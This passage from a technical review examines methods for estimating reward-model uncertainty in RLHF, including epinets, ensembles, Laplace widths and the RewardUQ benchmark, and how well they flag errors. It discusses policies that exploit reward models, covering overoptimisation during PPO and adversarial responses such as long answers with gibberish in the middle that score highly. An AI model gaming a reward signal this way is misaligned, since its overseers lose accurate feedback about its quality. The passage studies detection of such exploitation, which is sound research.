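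The prior network has random weights that never change. Before training, the learnable part outputs values close to zero, so the prior network supplies nearly all the variation. Training draws random values of v and minimises the ordinary prediction loss for each. For example, the prior network might contribute +0.3 to the reward of a training response under one value of v and −0.4 under another. If the labels determine that reward well, both deviations make the predictions worse, and the learnable part learns to cancel them by contributing −0.3 and +0.4. For a response unlike any in the training set, training has not fitted the right correction, so the prior network's variation remains. The anchor in a head ensemble preserves variation in the same way, by holding each head near a random starting function.

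The epinet receives the base network's features through a stop-gradient, so the base network learns from the loss only through its own output and doesn't adjust its features to suit the epinet. Osband and colleagues found that this more reliably produced models that performed well on new data. One can also freeze a trained base network and add an epinet to it, as they did with pretrained image classifiers. The base network runs once for each new response, and only the small parts run again for each index.

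How well the surviving variation matches the correct uncertainty depends on the prior network's scale and architecture, which the designer chooses. For linear regression with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues prove that an epinet with a suitable prior network converges to the exact Bayesian posterior as the index gains more dimensions, provided that training also adds index-dependent noise to the targets. The prior network and the added noise correspond to the two ingredients that anchored heads needed in the two-coordinate example. The proof doesn't cover deep networks trained on preference labels.

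The "epistemic neural network" in Dwaracherla and colleagues' work on preference learning consists of the ten anchored MLP heads described above, with an index that picks one of the ten. They call this architecture particularly simple and suggest that better ones exist. Their experiments are therefore evidence about an ensemble of heads and not about epinets, which the term can also refer to.

### Networks that predict a mean and a variance

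Some reward models output two numbers for each response, a mean reward r and a variance s². They are built on the assumption that the reward is a Gaussian random variable and that a labeller's choice depends on a draw from it. Training gives s² a different meaning from the variance of an ensemble, so the two are not interchangeable.

The predicted chance that A wins is now the average of the logistic function over the possible reward differences. Noise pulls this average towards 50%, and with very large variances it approaches 50% whatever the means are. For example, a mean difference of 2 gives A an 88% chance without noise, but about 78% if the variances of the two responses add up to 4. A network therefore fits the labels better by predicting a high s² for the kinds of response that labellers disagree about. If labellers split 60–40 on such responses, a million more labels will confirm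 the split and should not lower s², so s² mainly measures label noise, or aleatoric uncertainty.

For an unfamiliar response, the network extrapolates s² just as it extrapolates r, and it may be as wrong about one as about the other. Nothing in the loss makes s² rise as responses move away from the training data. Even for familiar responses, the labels often don't determine s². For example, a mean difference of 2 with a total variance of 4 predicts that A wins 78% of the time, but so does a mean difference of about 1.25 with no variance, so one comparison can't distinguish them. To tell them apart, the network needs comparisons of the same response with many others, or must rely on patterns across responses.

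Training several such networks can also capture epistemic uncertainty. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes Lou and colleagues' version of this design, which combines probabilistic heads with an ensemble. Each network's s² estimates the noise in the labels, while the disagreement between the networks' means estimates uncertainty about the reward function itself.

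## Tests against a gold model's labels

Methods that lower the reward of uncertain responses rely on uncertainty being high where the reward is wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes that some function of the uncertainty bounds the error in the reward. With a gold model, researchers can test this assumption on each response by training a reward model on the gold model's labels and measuring how far its predictions are from the gold model's.

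### Ensembles trained on an oracle's labels

In an early test of this kind, Gleave and Irving used human comparisons between machine-written summaries of Reddit posts, with 92,858 for training and 50,719 for testing. They trained their gold model, which they call the oracle, on the full set of human comparisons. They trained the ensembles on part of the data, with labels sampled from the oracle's probabilities. These were full ensembles in which every member started from the same pretrained language model, with 117 million, 417 million or 1.3 billion parameters.

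The measure of error was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's. If the oracle gives A a probability p and the ensemble gives it q, the divergence is

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. With p at 70% and q at 90%, it is 0.15. With p at 55% and q at 45%, it is only 0.02, even though the ensemble favours the wrong summary. The test therefore shows whether the ensemble is uncertain where its probabilities are far off, not whether it is uncertain where it picks the wrong winner. Gleave and Irving measured uncertainty as the variance between the members' probabilities that A wins, so arbitrary constants in the rewards had no effect.

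The Spearman correlation between variance and error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. At that peak, uncertainty explained about 13% of the variation in error (0.36 squared). If the two rankings are related as in a joint Gaussian distribution, a correlation of 0.36 means that the more uncertain of two random pairs has the larger error about 62% of the time. A correlation of 0.25 lowers this to 58%, compared with 50% by chance.

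Even a perfect estimate would score well below 100% on this scale, because it gives only the likely size of an error, and the actual error is a single random draw. Suppose errors are Gaussian, a method estimates their standard deviations exactly, and one pair's standard deviation is twice another's. The first pair will have the larger error only 70% of the time. So a correlation of 0.36, though weak, is closer to the best achievable than it looks.

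With bootstrapping, each ensemble member trained on a random half of the pairs, with every pair counted twice. The average correlation was slightly higher than without bootstrapping, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Larger models did modestly better than smaller ones.

Gleave and Irving also tested the ensembles on 2,284 comparisons between summaries of news articles, because estimates of epistemic uncertainty should work better on unfamiliar text. They describe the correlation as weak even in the best case. But the news articles may not have been very unfamiliar to these models. The largest reward model trained on the full human data agreed with human labels on 65.9% of the news pairs and 64.8% of the Reddit pairs, and the smallest agreed on 58.7% and 60.7%. Both differences are within the margin of error, so switching from Reddit to news did not noticeably hurt accuracy.

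### Choosing pairs to label

The oracle test was meant to explain why active learning had failed in an earlier experiment. Human comparisons are expensive, so Gleave and Irving had hoped to collect them for the pairs from which the model would learn most. They used active learning to select 4,096 human labels for a 417-million-parameter model. For each label, the procedure drew 16 unlabelled pairs at random and chose one. One version chose the pair with a predicted probability closest to 50%. Another chose the pair with the largest variance between ensemble members. A third, Thompson sampling, picked a member at random and chose the pair to which that member gave the highest reward. Over five training seeds, no version produced a significantly more accurate model than labelling random pairs did, on either Reddit posts or news.

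Choosing pairs with predicted preferences near 50% tends to select those with high aleatoric uncertainty, whose labels add little information. Choosing by the variance between ensemble members is supposed to avoid this, but it could have failed because the variance was poorly estimated or because choosing the largest variance is a poor rule. The pairs may also have all been about equally informative, in which case no method could have beaten random choice.

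Gleave and Irving mainly blame the estimate because of the low correlations in the oracle test. They also point out that Christiano and colleagues had used a similar rule successfully in about three quarters of their simulated robotics tasks and Atari games, which makes the rule a less likely cause. The oracle test doesn't show whether the pairs were equally informative. Gleave and Irving acknowledge that judging summaries is a narrow task, on which random choice may be hard to beat. Their procedure could also choose only from existing pairs, and newly written summaries might have been more informative.

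### Were the ensemble members too alike?

Gleave and Irving suspect that their uncertainty estimates were poor because all the ensemble members were fine-tuned from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it keeps each member close to the pretrained model, but this also keeps the members close to one another.

The members' similarity alone cannot lower a rank correlation. If they disagreed half as much on every pair, the order of the pairs would be the same, and so would Spearman's ρ. Similarity can explain a lower correlation only if the members share a large error on some pairs without disagreeing more than usual. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses this situation by splitting each model's error into a part common to all J models, with variance τ², and an independent part, with variance σ². The expected disagreement is then σ²(J − 1)/J, which does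 not depend on τ², while the expected squared error of the average prediction is τ² + σ²/J. Disagreement can still predict shared errors indirectly if difficult pairs tend to produce both shared and independent errors.

Reward models seem to get some of their errors from pretraining. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how reward models ranked possible one-word answers to the same question, and concluded that the models appear to inherit idiosyncratic biases from their pretrained base. The evidence is mixed, because in a regression with several factors, the models' benchmark ranking accounted for most of the variation that the base model had seemed to explain.

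Ensemble members that share a base model can still disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward heads on a single frozen Gemma model with two billion parameters, and the heads disagreed on RewardBench pairs. Varied pretraining may also help less than expected. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied language models that simulate users and found that 58% of the variance in error was common to all the simulators. For differences between estimates, disagreement still separated invalid results from valid ones with an AUC of 0.87, so a random invalid result had more disagreement than a random valid one 87% of the time. An ensemble with only one model from each pretraining family scored 0.88. Simulating users is a different task from scoring responses, but the result shows that members can share much of their error and still tend to disagree more when a result is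 invalid.

The improvement from 3 to 42 members is weak evidence about diversity. A standard deviation computed from three members has a sampling error of about 50%, compared with 11% for 42 members, and this noise alone lowers the correlation. Gleave and Irving suggest that thousands of members might be enough for good estimates. But if sampling noise accounts for the whole rise in correlation from 0.25 to 0.36, even an infinitely large ensemble would reach only about 0.37, by a rough calculation.

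The explanation is plausible but unproven, and a direct test would repeat the oracle experiment with separately pretrained ensemble members. Gleave and Irving recommend such ensembles but did not train any. Eisenstein and colleagues did, and their members disagreed more, but this helps only if they disagree on the responses that the models misjudge.

### The last-layer width during reinforcement learning

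Zhang and colleagues compute their confidence width from the last-layer embeddings of a single reward model. They tested it while a policy was learning to exploit that model. The two datasets were Anthropic HH, which has about 170,000 dialogues, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and TL;DR, which has the same kind of Reddit summaries that Gleave and Irving used. The gold models were LLaMA models with 13 billion parameters, and the reward model was a LLaMA model with 7 billion. They trained the reward model on labels sampled from the gold model's probabilities, with a further 30% of pairs mislabelled at random, and it reached an accuracy of 69% on Anthropic HH and 76% on TL;DR.

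The researchers then trained a policy for 1,500 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy to make overoptimisation as severe as possible. Every ten steps, they recorded the policy's responses, the reward from the 7B model, the gold reward and the uncertainty. For comparison, they also measured disagreement within two ensembles, one with three 7B models and the other with three 3B models, whose combined size is closer to that of a single 7B model.

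The width generally increased as the gap between the learned reward and the gold reward grew. The 3B ensemble's disagreement followed the gap less closely, and on TL;DR it did not rise steadily with the gap. Using five 3B models instead of three did not help. Zhang and colleagues plot these relationships but report no correlation coefficients, so one cannot compare their strength with Gleave and Irving's 0.36.

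They also tried a Gaussian process, a regression method that reports a variance with each prediction, on embeddings of 2,000 random training examples. On Anthropic HH, it did about as well as the width. On TL;DR, its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, when the learned and gold rewards were still close, so it would have raised a false alarm.

Reading this as a response-by-response test has two problems. First, much of the relationship may reflect the progress of training. Suppose the average uncertainty doubles over the run while the average gap grows from 0 to 3, but at any given step the uncertain responses are no worse than the others. Uncertainty and error would still rise together in a plot of the whole run. A developer could use such an estimate to decide when to stop training, but not which response to distrust. A shared trend does not guarantee success, though, since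 the 3B ensemble failed on TL;DR in the same run.

The comparison also favours the width, because the gap on the horizontal axis appears to be the error of the 7B model, the model that produces the width. If so, the 3B ensemble had to predict the errors of a different, larger model. The ensemble's members came from OpenLLaMA, a separate reproduction of LLaMA, so the ensemble and the 7B model differed in pretraining as well as in size and method.

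Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the width leads to better policies. This time they trained the reward models on human labels. GPT-4 compared the final responses twice, with the order swapped, and three people decided cases where it was inconsistent or called a tie. The evaluation used 200 prompts from Anthropic HH and 100 from TL;DR.

One version reduces each response's reward by a penalty for the response's width. Another, AdvPO, searches the confidence region for the one set of final weights that gives the policy's responses the lowest average reward, and trains the policy against those weights. No single set of weights is the worst for every response, so AdvPO is less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately. It also measures the policy's reward relative to the reward of reasonably good reference responses. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for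 the method named first.

| Comparison | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Width penalty vs plain PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| Width penalty vs 3B-ensemble penalty | 39.5 / 29.5 / 31 | 64 / 8 / 26 |
| AdvPO vs plain PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| AdvPO vs PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| AdvPO vs width penalty | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
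| AdvPO vs AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |
| AdvPO vs LoRA-ensemble penalty | 65.5 / 15.5 / 19 | 84 / 0 / 16 |

The plain width penalty gives the clearest evidence about the uncertainty estimate. On Anthropic HH, it won 67 comparisons against PPO and lost 54, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On TL;DR, it won 50 and lost 30, which is less likely to be due to chance. Its larger win over the 3B ensemble on TL;DR may have little to do with uncertainty, because the ensemble policy also got its rewards from smaller models.

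Much of AdvPO's 57-point lead over PPO on TL;DR came from the reference responses, since the lead fell to 16 points when PPO had them too. AdvPO also beat a penalty based on five LoRA adapters by a wide margin, but the two methods differ in both how they estimate uncertainty and how they use it.

### Ordinary and adversarial responses

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, separated ordinary responses from responses chosen to fool a reward model. They relabeled a preference dataset with a gold model, NVIDIA's public Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama reward models on the new labels. The two models differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data, and the researchers used their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty.

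On ordinary responses, the Pearson correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05. The researchers then trained an adversarial policy to write responses that the first reward model scored highly and the second scored as low as possible. On these responses, the correlation was −0.70. They conclude that high disagreement is a useful sign of poor quality, but that low disagreement provides little information about quality.

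The first figure does not contradict Gleave and Irving's weak positive correlation, because the gold score measures quality and the KL divergence measures error. If the two models disagree most about the responses they misjudge, and underrate as many of these as they overrate, disagreement can track the size of the error perfectly and still have no correlation with quality. Penalising uncertain responses would then work poorly, because it would penalise good ones as often as bad ones.

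The −0.70 correlation between disagreement and gold score is not surprising. The first model gave similar scores to the ordinary and the adversarial responses, so differences in disagreement mostly reflected how low the second model's score was, and the second model had learned from the gold model's labels. The correlation does show that a model with the same backbone and data often avoided the first model's mistake, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that such models are too alike. But the adversarial policy searched only for mistakes that the second model did not share, and Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss responses that every model wrongly scores highly.

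Within that limit, a high score with extreme disagreement was a reliable warning. For each of 128 prompts, the researchers took the most uncertain of four adversarial responses. They counted that response as a success if the first model scored it above the average ordinary response and the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. This happened for 93% of the training prompts and all of the test prompts. A policy that had trained for too long against the first model produced such responses less than 3% of the time. It often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as excessive formatting, so ordinary training may seldom produce the cases that disagreement detects best.

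A later comparison covers more methods but uses preference datasets instead of a gold model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) kept the half of the responses with the lowest uncertainty in each of three datasets and measured the prediction error on those responses. Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles and methods that predict an interval generally did better than keeping a random half, but their performance was inconsistent across datasets and error measures. The paper's proposed method did best.

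The newer studies therefore largely support the early finding that uncertainty is only weakly informative about error on ordinary responses. They also find that very high disagreement can be informative. The gold-model experiments by Gleave and Irving, Zhang and colleagues, and Bukharin and colleagues do not include dropout, a Laplace approximation over LoRA weights or an epinet, so they cannot show how those methods rank.

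### When the gold model is wrong

All these gold models make mistakes. When trained on the full human data, as the oracle was, Gleave and Irving's reward models agreed with human labels on only 61% to 65% of Reddit test pairs. Some of that disagreement comes from noise in the human labels, but some must come from errors in the models. Bukharin and colleagues attacked their own gold model, the 70B Nemotron, and found that it could give high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle. Human judges confirmed that the attack succeeded in 83% of the cases they examined.

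If the gold model makes a mistake that the tested model avoids, the experiment records an error where there is none. This usually makes a good uncertainty estimate look worse than it is. Mistakes that both models make have the opposite effect. Suppose a reward model is wrong on 300 of 1,000 pairs and the gold model makes the same mistake on 100 of them. The experiment counts only the other 200 errors. If the uncertainty is high on 120 of those 200 and on none of the shared mistakes, the method appears to catch 60% of the errors but really catches 40%. An ensemble is also more likely to agree on shared mistakes than on others, because whatever misled the gold model may have misled every member.

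The gold models and tested models in these experiments could easily have made the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues used LLaMA models for both, and they trained their gold model on human labels for the same pairs that it later relabelled. Bukharin and colleagues used Llama 3.1 models for both. The random label noise that Zhang and colleagues added does not imitate a consistent human mistake.

One result suggests that it can matter a great deal whether the gold model and the reward model come from the same family. Bukharin and colleagues used language models as well as people to judge their attacks on three public reward models. Llama 405B confirmed 99% of the attacks on a reward model built on Google's Gemma and 82% of those on NVIDIA's 340B Nemotron, close to the human figures of 100% and 79%. But it confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70B Nemotron, which is built on Llama, while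 the human judges confirmed 83% and DeepSeek-R1, a model from another developer, confirmed 71%. Llama 405B may have trouble noticing gibberish buried in a long answer, whichever reward model the gibberish fools. But if it missed these attacks because of training that the Llama models have in common, a Llama gold model would have labelled most of those bad responses as good.

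## Four methods compared on a curated benchmark

A gold model can share mistakes with the reward models it is meant to check, but curated labels avoid much of this problem. In February 2026, *RewardUQ* used them to compare four methods on the same data: 20 multilayer perceptron (MLP) heads on a frozen backbone, eight LoRA adapters, 20 dropout masks in a DPO policy, and a Bayesian linear head, which puts a Gaussian over the last layer's weights.

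### Backbones, training data and tuning

The comparison used ten backbones from two families. Six were general-purpose Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The other four, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, were Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. Because LoRA adapters and dropout need more computing power, the researchers ran them only on the six backbones with up to 4 billion parameters. On the four larger backbones, they compared only the MLP heads and the Bayesian head.

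With a Skywork backbone, the Bayesian head's uncertainty estimate accounts only for the pairs used to train the head, not the 26 million others used earlier to train the backbone. If those earlier pairs taught the backbone to overrate some kind of response, the estimate won't reflect that error.

Each reward model was trained on one of three datasets, in a single pass. UltraFeedback has about 62,000 pairs labeled by an AI judge. According to *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the judge scores four responses to each prompt. The best becomes the preferred response, and a random one of the other three becomes the rejected response. The Skywork preference dataset has about 77,000 pairs, and the mixture used for the Tülu 3 language model has about 273,000.

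The researchers tuned each method separately for each backbone, using only UltraFeedback. They tried 27 combinations of settings for the MLP heads and for dropout, and nine for the LoRA adapters and the Bayesian head. They first discarded poorly calibrated combinations, then kept the one with the best ranking score on about 1,000 validation pairs. They apparently reused these settings for the other two training sets. Finally, they tested every model on RewardBench.

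### Where RewardBench's labels come from

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) takes most of its test pairs from existing datasets. The way the researchers constructed a pair usually determined which response should win. People then checked the result, but no panel of annotators voted on it.

| Category | Pairs | What makes a response the preferred one |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | It comes from a stronger model (290 pairs) or has a much higher GPT-4 score (68 pairs) |
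| Chat Hard | 456 | It has a slightly higher GPT-4 score (37 pairs) or follows the instruction better, according to the people who curated the LLMBar dataset (419 pairs) |
| Safety | 740 | It refuses a harmful request (490 pairs) or answers a harmless one that sounds harmful (250 pairs) |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | It is correct code and the other has a bug (984 pairs), or it is a reference solution to a maths problem that a language model got wrong (447 pairs) |

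The categories add up to 2,985 pairs, though the paper's text gives 2,958.

In 100 of the Chat pairs, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred response and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, wrote the rejected one. In 95 others, the researchers picked two models whose responses have almost the same average length, so that length would not indicate which response was preferred. They read the pairs and threw out about 10% of the responses that came with GPT-4 scores. They were instructed not to skip a pair just because the choice was hard, but they often dropped pairs in which both responses were wrong.

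Some errors survived these checks. In one accepted pair that Lambert and colleagues print as an example, the task is to count how often the words "Amazon", "river" and "you" appear in a paragraph. "Amazon" appears seven times, but the preferred answer gives two and the rejected answer gives one, so a reward model's uncertainty about which is better would be justified. In the 37 closest GPT-4 comparisons, the responses differed mostly in style, and the researchers accepted the label if there was some reason for it.

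The Safety labels follow a rule about what a model should refuse, so a reward model that learned a different rule can get them wrong even if its training data was clean. The Reasoning labels depend least on opinion, but in the maths pairs, people wrote all the preferred solutions and a model wrote all the rejected ones. A reward model could therefore get many of these pairs right by recognising the writing style.

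RewardBench also has a fifth section with about 17,000 pairs from older preference datasets, many of them with human labels. *RewardUQ* tested only on the other four. According to Lambert and colleagues, disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on some of the older datasets to 60–70%. Every pair in the four curated categories is supposed to have a right answer, so these categories contain little aleatoric uncertainty. This makes them a cleaner test of whether a method detects the reward model's errors, but a limited test of how it handles real disagreement between annotators.

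*RewardUQ* gives each category a quarter of the weight and, within Reasoning, weights maths and code equally. A Chat pair therefore counts about five and a half times as much as a code pair. However, most of the errors are likely to come from Chat Hard. The best open model in Lambert and colleagues' ranking got 97% of Chat pairs right, with about 11 errors, but only 77% of Chat Hard pairs. Chat Hard accounted for 63% of the model's weighted errors.

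Many of the Chat Hard pairs are trick questions. In one group of 134, the rejected response is a good answer to a slightly different instruction. Starling-RM-34B, a reward model, got 91% of LLMBar's ordinary pairs right but only 31% of these. Guessing would have given 50%, so the model must have systematically preferred the wrong answer. Safety has similar cases. UltraRM-13b preferred the refusal for only 18% of the dangerous requests. The members of an ensemble could share such a preference and agree on the wrong answer, so these pairs are useful for finding confident errors. The published ranking scores are averages over all four categories, so they don't show how each method did on the trick questions.

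### Confident-true and confident-false rates

*RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the two responses' intervals, from r − βu to r + βu, don't overlap, which means that

|r_A − r_B| > β(u_A + u_B)

Suppose the rewards are 2 and 1 and β is 2. If u is 0.2 for both responses, the intervals run from 1.6 to 2.4 and from 0.6 to 1.4, and the prediction is confident. If u is 0.3, the intervals run from 1.4 to 2.6 and from 0.4 to 1.6, and the prediction is not confident.

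The confident-true rate, CT, is the share of all pairs on which the prediction is confident and right. The confident-false rate, CF, is the share on which it is confident and wrong. A good method has a high CT and a low CF. To rank methods by a single number, *RewardUQ* combines the two rates with the win rate w, which is the share of pairs the reward model gets right:

RS = CT / (w + α(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + αw)

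The constant α lies between 0 and 1. When α is 0, the score is the share of right predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident, so accuracy itself doesn't affect it. When α is 1, the score is CT − CF, which depends heavily on accuracy. The researchers chose 0.2 to balance the two.

If the reward model gets 80 of 100 pairs right and α is 0.2, the denominators are 0.84 and 0.36. A cautious method with 40 confident-true and 4 confident-false predictions scores 0.40/0.84 − 0.04/0.36 = 0.365. A bolder method with 60 and 10 scores 0.437. The bolder method ranks higher even though it makes 2.5 times as many confident errors and a larger share of its confident predictions are wrong (14% instead of 9%).

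| Method, with 80 of 100 pairs right | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 0.2 | Score at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.365 | 0.36 |
| Bold | 60 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.437 | 0.50 |
| No uncertainty estimate | 80 | 20 | 0.00 | 0.397 | 0.60 |

The last row is an ordinary reward model. Its u is zero for every response, so the intervals never overlap and every prediction counts as confident. At α = 0.2, it beats the cautious method, which kept 16 of its 20 errors out of the confident group. The cautious method beats the bold method only if α is below about 0.05.

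The score works this way because, at this win rate, one confident error cancels only 2.3 confident successes. Any extra batch of confident predictions raises the score if more than 70% of them are right, and the reward model is already right 80% of the time. That penalty may suit someone who filters a dataset and can tolerate a few bad labels, but it seems low for reinforcement learning, where a policy can exploit even a few confident errors.

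The score can also fall when the reward model improves. Suppose the cautious method's reward model corrects 10 of its 16 unconfident errors but remains unconfident about those pairs. The win rate rises to 90% and none of the confident predictions change, yet the score drops from 0.365 to 0.292. This happens because the formula penalises the share of errors that are confident, and the four confident errors rise from 20% of all errors to 40%. The researchers acknowledge that their score involves trade-offs and may not capture everything that matters in practice.

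### What the comparison found

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it trailed the MLP heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback, so the researchers make no general recommendation. They conclude that the backbone's size and earlier training mattered most.

Earlier training mattered most for the two methods with frozen embeddings, the MLP heads and the Bayesian head. On the generic Qwen 3 backbones, they did worse than the LoRA adapters and dropout, which both adapt the backbone to the preference data. On the Skywork backbones, the two heads improved considerably. This is expected, because training a generic language model does little to organise its embeddings by how good a response is. Earlier studies mostly used generic backbones, and the researchers argue that a backbone already trained as a reward model might have given better results.

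Much of this improvement may come from better accuracy rather than better uncertainty estimates. For a reward model with no uncertainty estimate, increasing the win rate from 80% to 90% raises the ranking score from 0.397 to 0.621, and the Skywork backbones had higher win rates. The researchers reply that these backbones also had a better balance of confident-true and confident-false predictions. But a reward model that scores good and bad responses further apart gets fewer overlapping intervals, even if u is no more informative.

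A useful control would give every response the same u, so that confidence depended only on the difference between the two rewards. If the control did as well as the four methods, their estimates would add nothing to what an ordinary reward model already provides. None of the four methods does this.

Ranking scores rose less and less as the backbones grew. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence in larger models, but the confident-false rate fell with size, only more slowly than the confident-true rate rose. Suppose a larger backbone improves the bold method in the table from 80 to 90 right predictions, 70 of them confident. If its confident errors fall from 10 to 8, their share of all errors still rises from 50% to 80%, and its score rises only from 0.437 to 0.475. Larger models may correct their doubtful errors first and leave the confident ones, which would look like diminishing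 returns under this score. In the calibration plots, however, the smaller models tended to be slightly overconfident when their predictions moved away from 50%.

Calibration differed little between methods. The expected calibration error generally stayed below 0.10, but it uses only the average rewards, so it would be the same if every u were zero. *RewardUQ* therefore adds an expected bound calibration error (EBCE), which checks the highest and lowest preference probabilities that the intervals allow. If the upper bounds in a bin average 80% and the response wins 85% of the time, that bin has an error of 5 points, but it would have none if the upper bounds averaged 95%. The EBCE was generally below 0.04, and below 0.01 in the plots for the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models.

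A low EBCE shows that the intervals are not too narrow, but it doesn't penalize intervals that are too wide. A method that allowed every probability from 0% to 100% would have a perfect EBCE and would never be confident about anything. The clearest failure was the MLP heads on the generic 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 backbone. Their bound error rose sharply, their ranking score was poor, and the researchers suspect overfitting. The LoRA adapters and dropout were never tested on a backbone of that size, so this result doesn't show that they would have done better.

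### How interval widths affect the ranking

The intervals for the MLP heads and dropout use a multiplier β of 2, so they would contain the true reward 95% of the time if u were the exact standard deviation of a Gaussian reward. The Bayesian head's intervals use a β of 0.5 and would contain it only 38% of the time under the same assumption. The researchers fixed these values rather than including them in the search over settings.

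A smaller multiplier may be justified for the Bayesian head because it could offset the part of the head's u that cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. But the choice of multiplier also helps determine which method wins. If the Bayesian head gives both responses a u of 0.3, a multiplier of 0.5 requires a reward difference of 0.3, so a difference of 1 counts as confident. A multiplier of 2 would require 1.2, so the same difference would not.

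The cautious and bold methods in the table could be the same method with two interval widths. The cautious version makes 44 confident predictions and the bold version 70. If narrowing the intervals adds 26 confident predictions, 20 right and 6 wrong, the cautious version's results become the bold version's. The ranking score rises from 0.365 to 0.437, although the order of the pairs by uncertainty hasn't changed. So a difference of that size between two methods doesn't necessarily mean that one is better at finding errors.

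A fairer comparison would adjust each method's multiplier until all methods were confident on the same share of pairs, then count the confident errors. One could also set the multiplier from held-out data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* does something similar with conformal prediction, which sets the width of its intervals from errors on held-out examples.

The intervals also treat the two responses separately, so reward models that agree on the preference can still count as unconfident, as the four models in the earlier example would. The centring penalty should limit this problem, but the MLP heads on three backbones were trained without it. Even if the models' scores had no constant offsets and the errors on the two responses were independent, adding the two widths would be stricter than necessary. When both responses have the same u, the standard deviation of their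 difference is 1.41u, but the rule with a multiplier of 2 requires a difference of 4u, or 2.8 standard deviations. The rule for the Bayesian head requires 0.7 standard deviations.

The size of this effect for each method depends on how strongly the errors for the two responses are correlated. If an ensemble's members disagree mostly about how high a prompt's scores are overall, the ensemble loses many confident predictions, both right and wrong, that it would keep with intervals for the reward difference.

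### Other limits of the design

Tuning may explain why the two frozen-backbone methods switched order on UltraFeedback. The researchers chose settings only for that training set, and they tried three times as many combinations for the MLP heads as for the Bayesian head. With 1,000 validation pairs, a ranking score like the cautious method's has a standard error of about 0.024, so a search over 27 combinations can produce a higher score by chance. The Bayesian head's lead on the other training sets could mean that its settings transfer better, which would be useful in practice but wouldn't show that it detects errors better.

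For all six backbones, the search for dropout settings selected the highest learning rate and the lowest DPO constant tested, so better settings may lie outside that range. Dropout was also tested only with DPO training, while the other three methods used reward heads, so the comparison can't separate the effect of dropout from the effect of DPO. Lambert and colleagues found large differences between these two types of model on RewardBench. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, a DPO model, got 90% of the Reasoning pairs right but only 54% of the Chat pairs, and many reward models with heads had the opposite pattern.

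The LoRA and MLP ensembles differ in size as well as in where their members vary. The LoRA ensemble has eight members instead of 20, so by the earlier approximation its u has a sampling error of about 27%, compared with 16% for the MLP heads. LoRA also adapts the backbone, so its better results on generic Qwen 3 could come from better embeddings, even though its estimate of the disagreement is noisier.

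The comparison includes neither an epinet nor a full ensemble. Without a full ensemble, it can't show whether separately trained reward models would catch errors that heads on one backbone miss, which is the main reason to train one. It also doesn't report a direct correlation between u and error. RewardBench gives only a winner for each pair, so one can't rank the errors by size as Gleave and Irving did with their gold model. But one could measure how often a random wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a random right one. That number would not depend on the multiplier, and it would measure how well uncertainty separates wrong predictions from right ones, which the ranking score mixes with accuracy and interval width.

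### Later versions and follow-up work

An earlier version of the study was accepted for a workshop at the EurIPS conference in November 2025, according to the *RewardUQ* code repository. The February 2026 version appears to be the latest, and there seem to be no independent reruns or published replies as of early October 2026. The code is public, so others could rerun the comparison with equal coverage or with intervals for the reward difference.

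*ActiveUltraFeedback*, by some of the same researchers, followed in March 2026. It uses an ensemble of MLP heads on a frozen backbone, but it compares rules for choosing which responses to label, not methods for estimating uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* is closer to a second comparison of uncertainty methods, though it uses different datasets and measures from *RewardUQ* and leaves larger backbones to future work. It finds that dropout and ensembles perform inconsistently across datasets, which agrees with *RewardUQ*, where no method was best overall.

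RewardBench has a harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses new prompts collected from people instead of prompts from existing evaluations. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it on average. With more errors, it would be possible to estimate more precisely the share of errors that reward models make confidently. New prompts would also ease the concern that the Skywork backbones' 26 million training pairs may include some that closely resemble the test. *ActiveUltraFeedback* already tests its reward models on RewardBench 2, but *RewardUQ* used only the original.

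## Tests on verifiable answers and unfamiliar prompts

A reward model trained on everyday chat may score an unfamiliar chemistry answer correctly and misjudge a kind of chat response it has seen thousands of times. Detecting that an input differs from the training data (novelty detection) is therefore different from detecting that a score is wrong (error detection). The last-layer Laplace u stays the same when every label is reversed. It detects novelty, and it detects errors only to the extent that they are more common on unfamiliar inputs.

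Few studies of reward models report uncertainty on mathematics or code, where answers can be verified, and most of those test a single method.

### A reward model that measures distance

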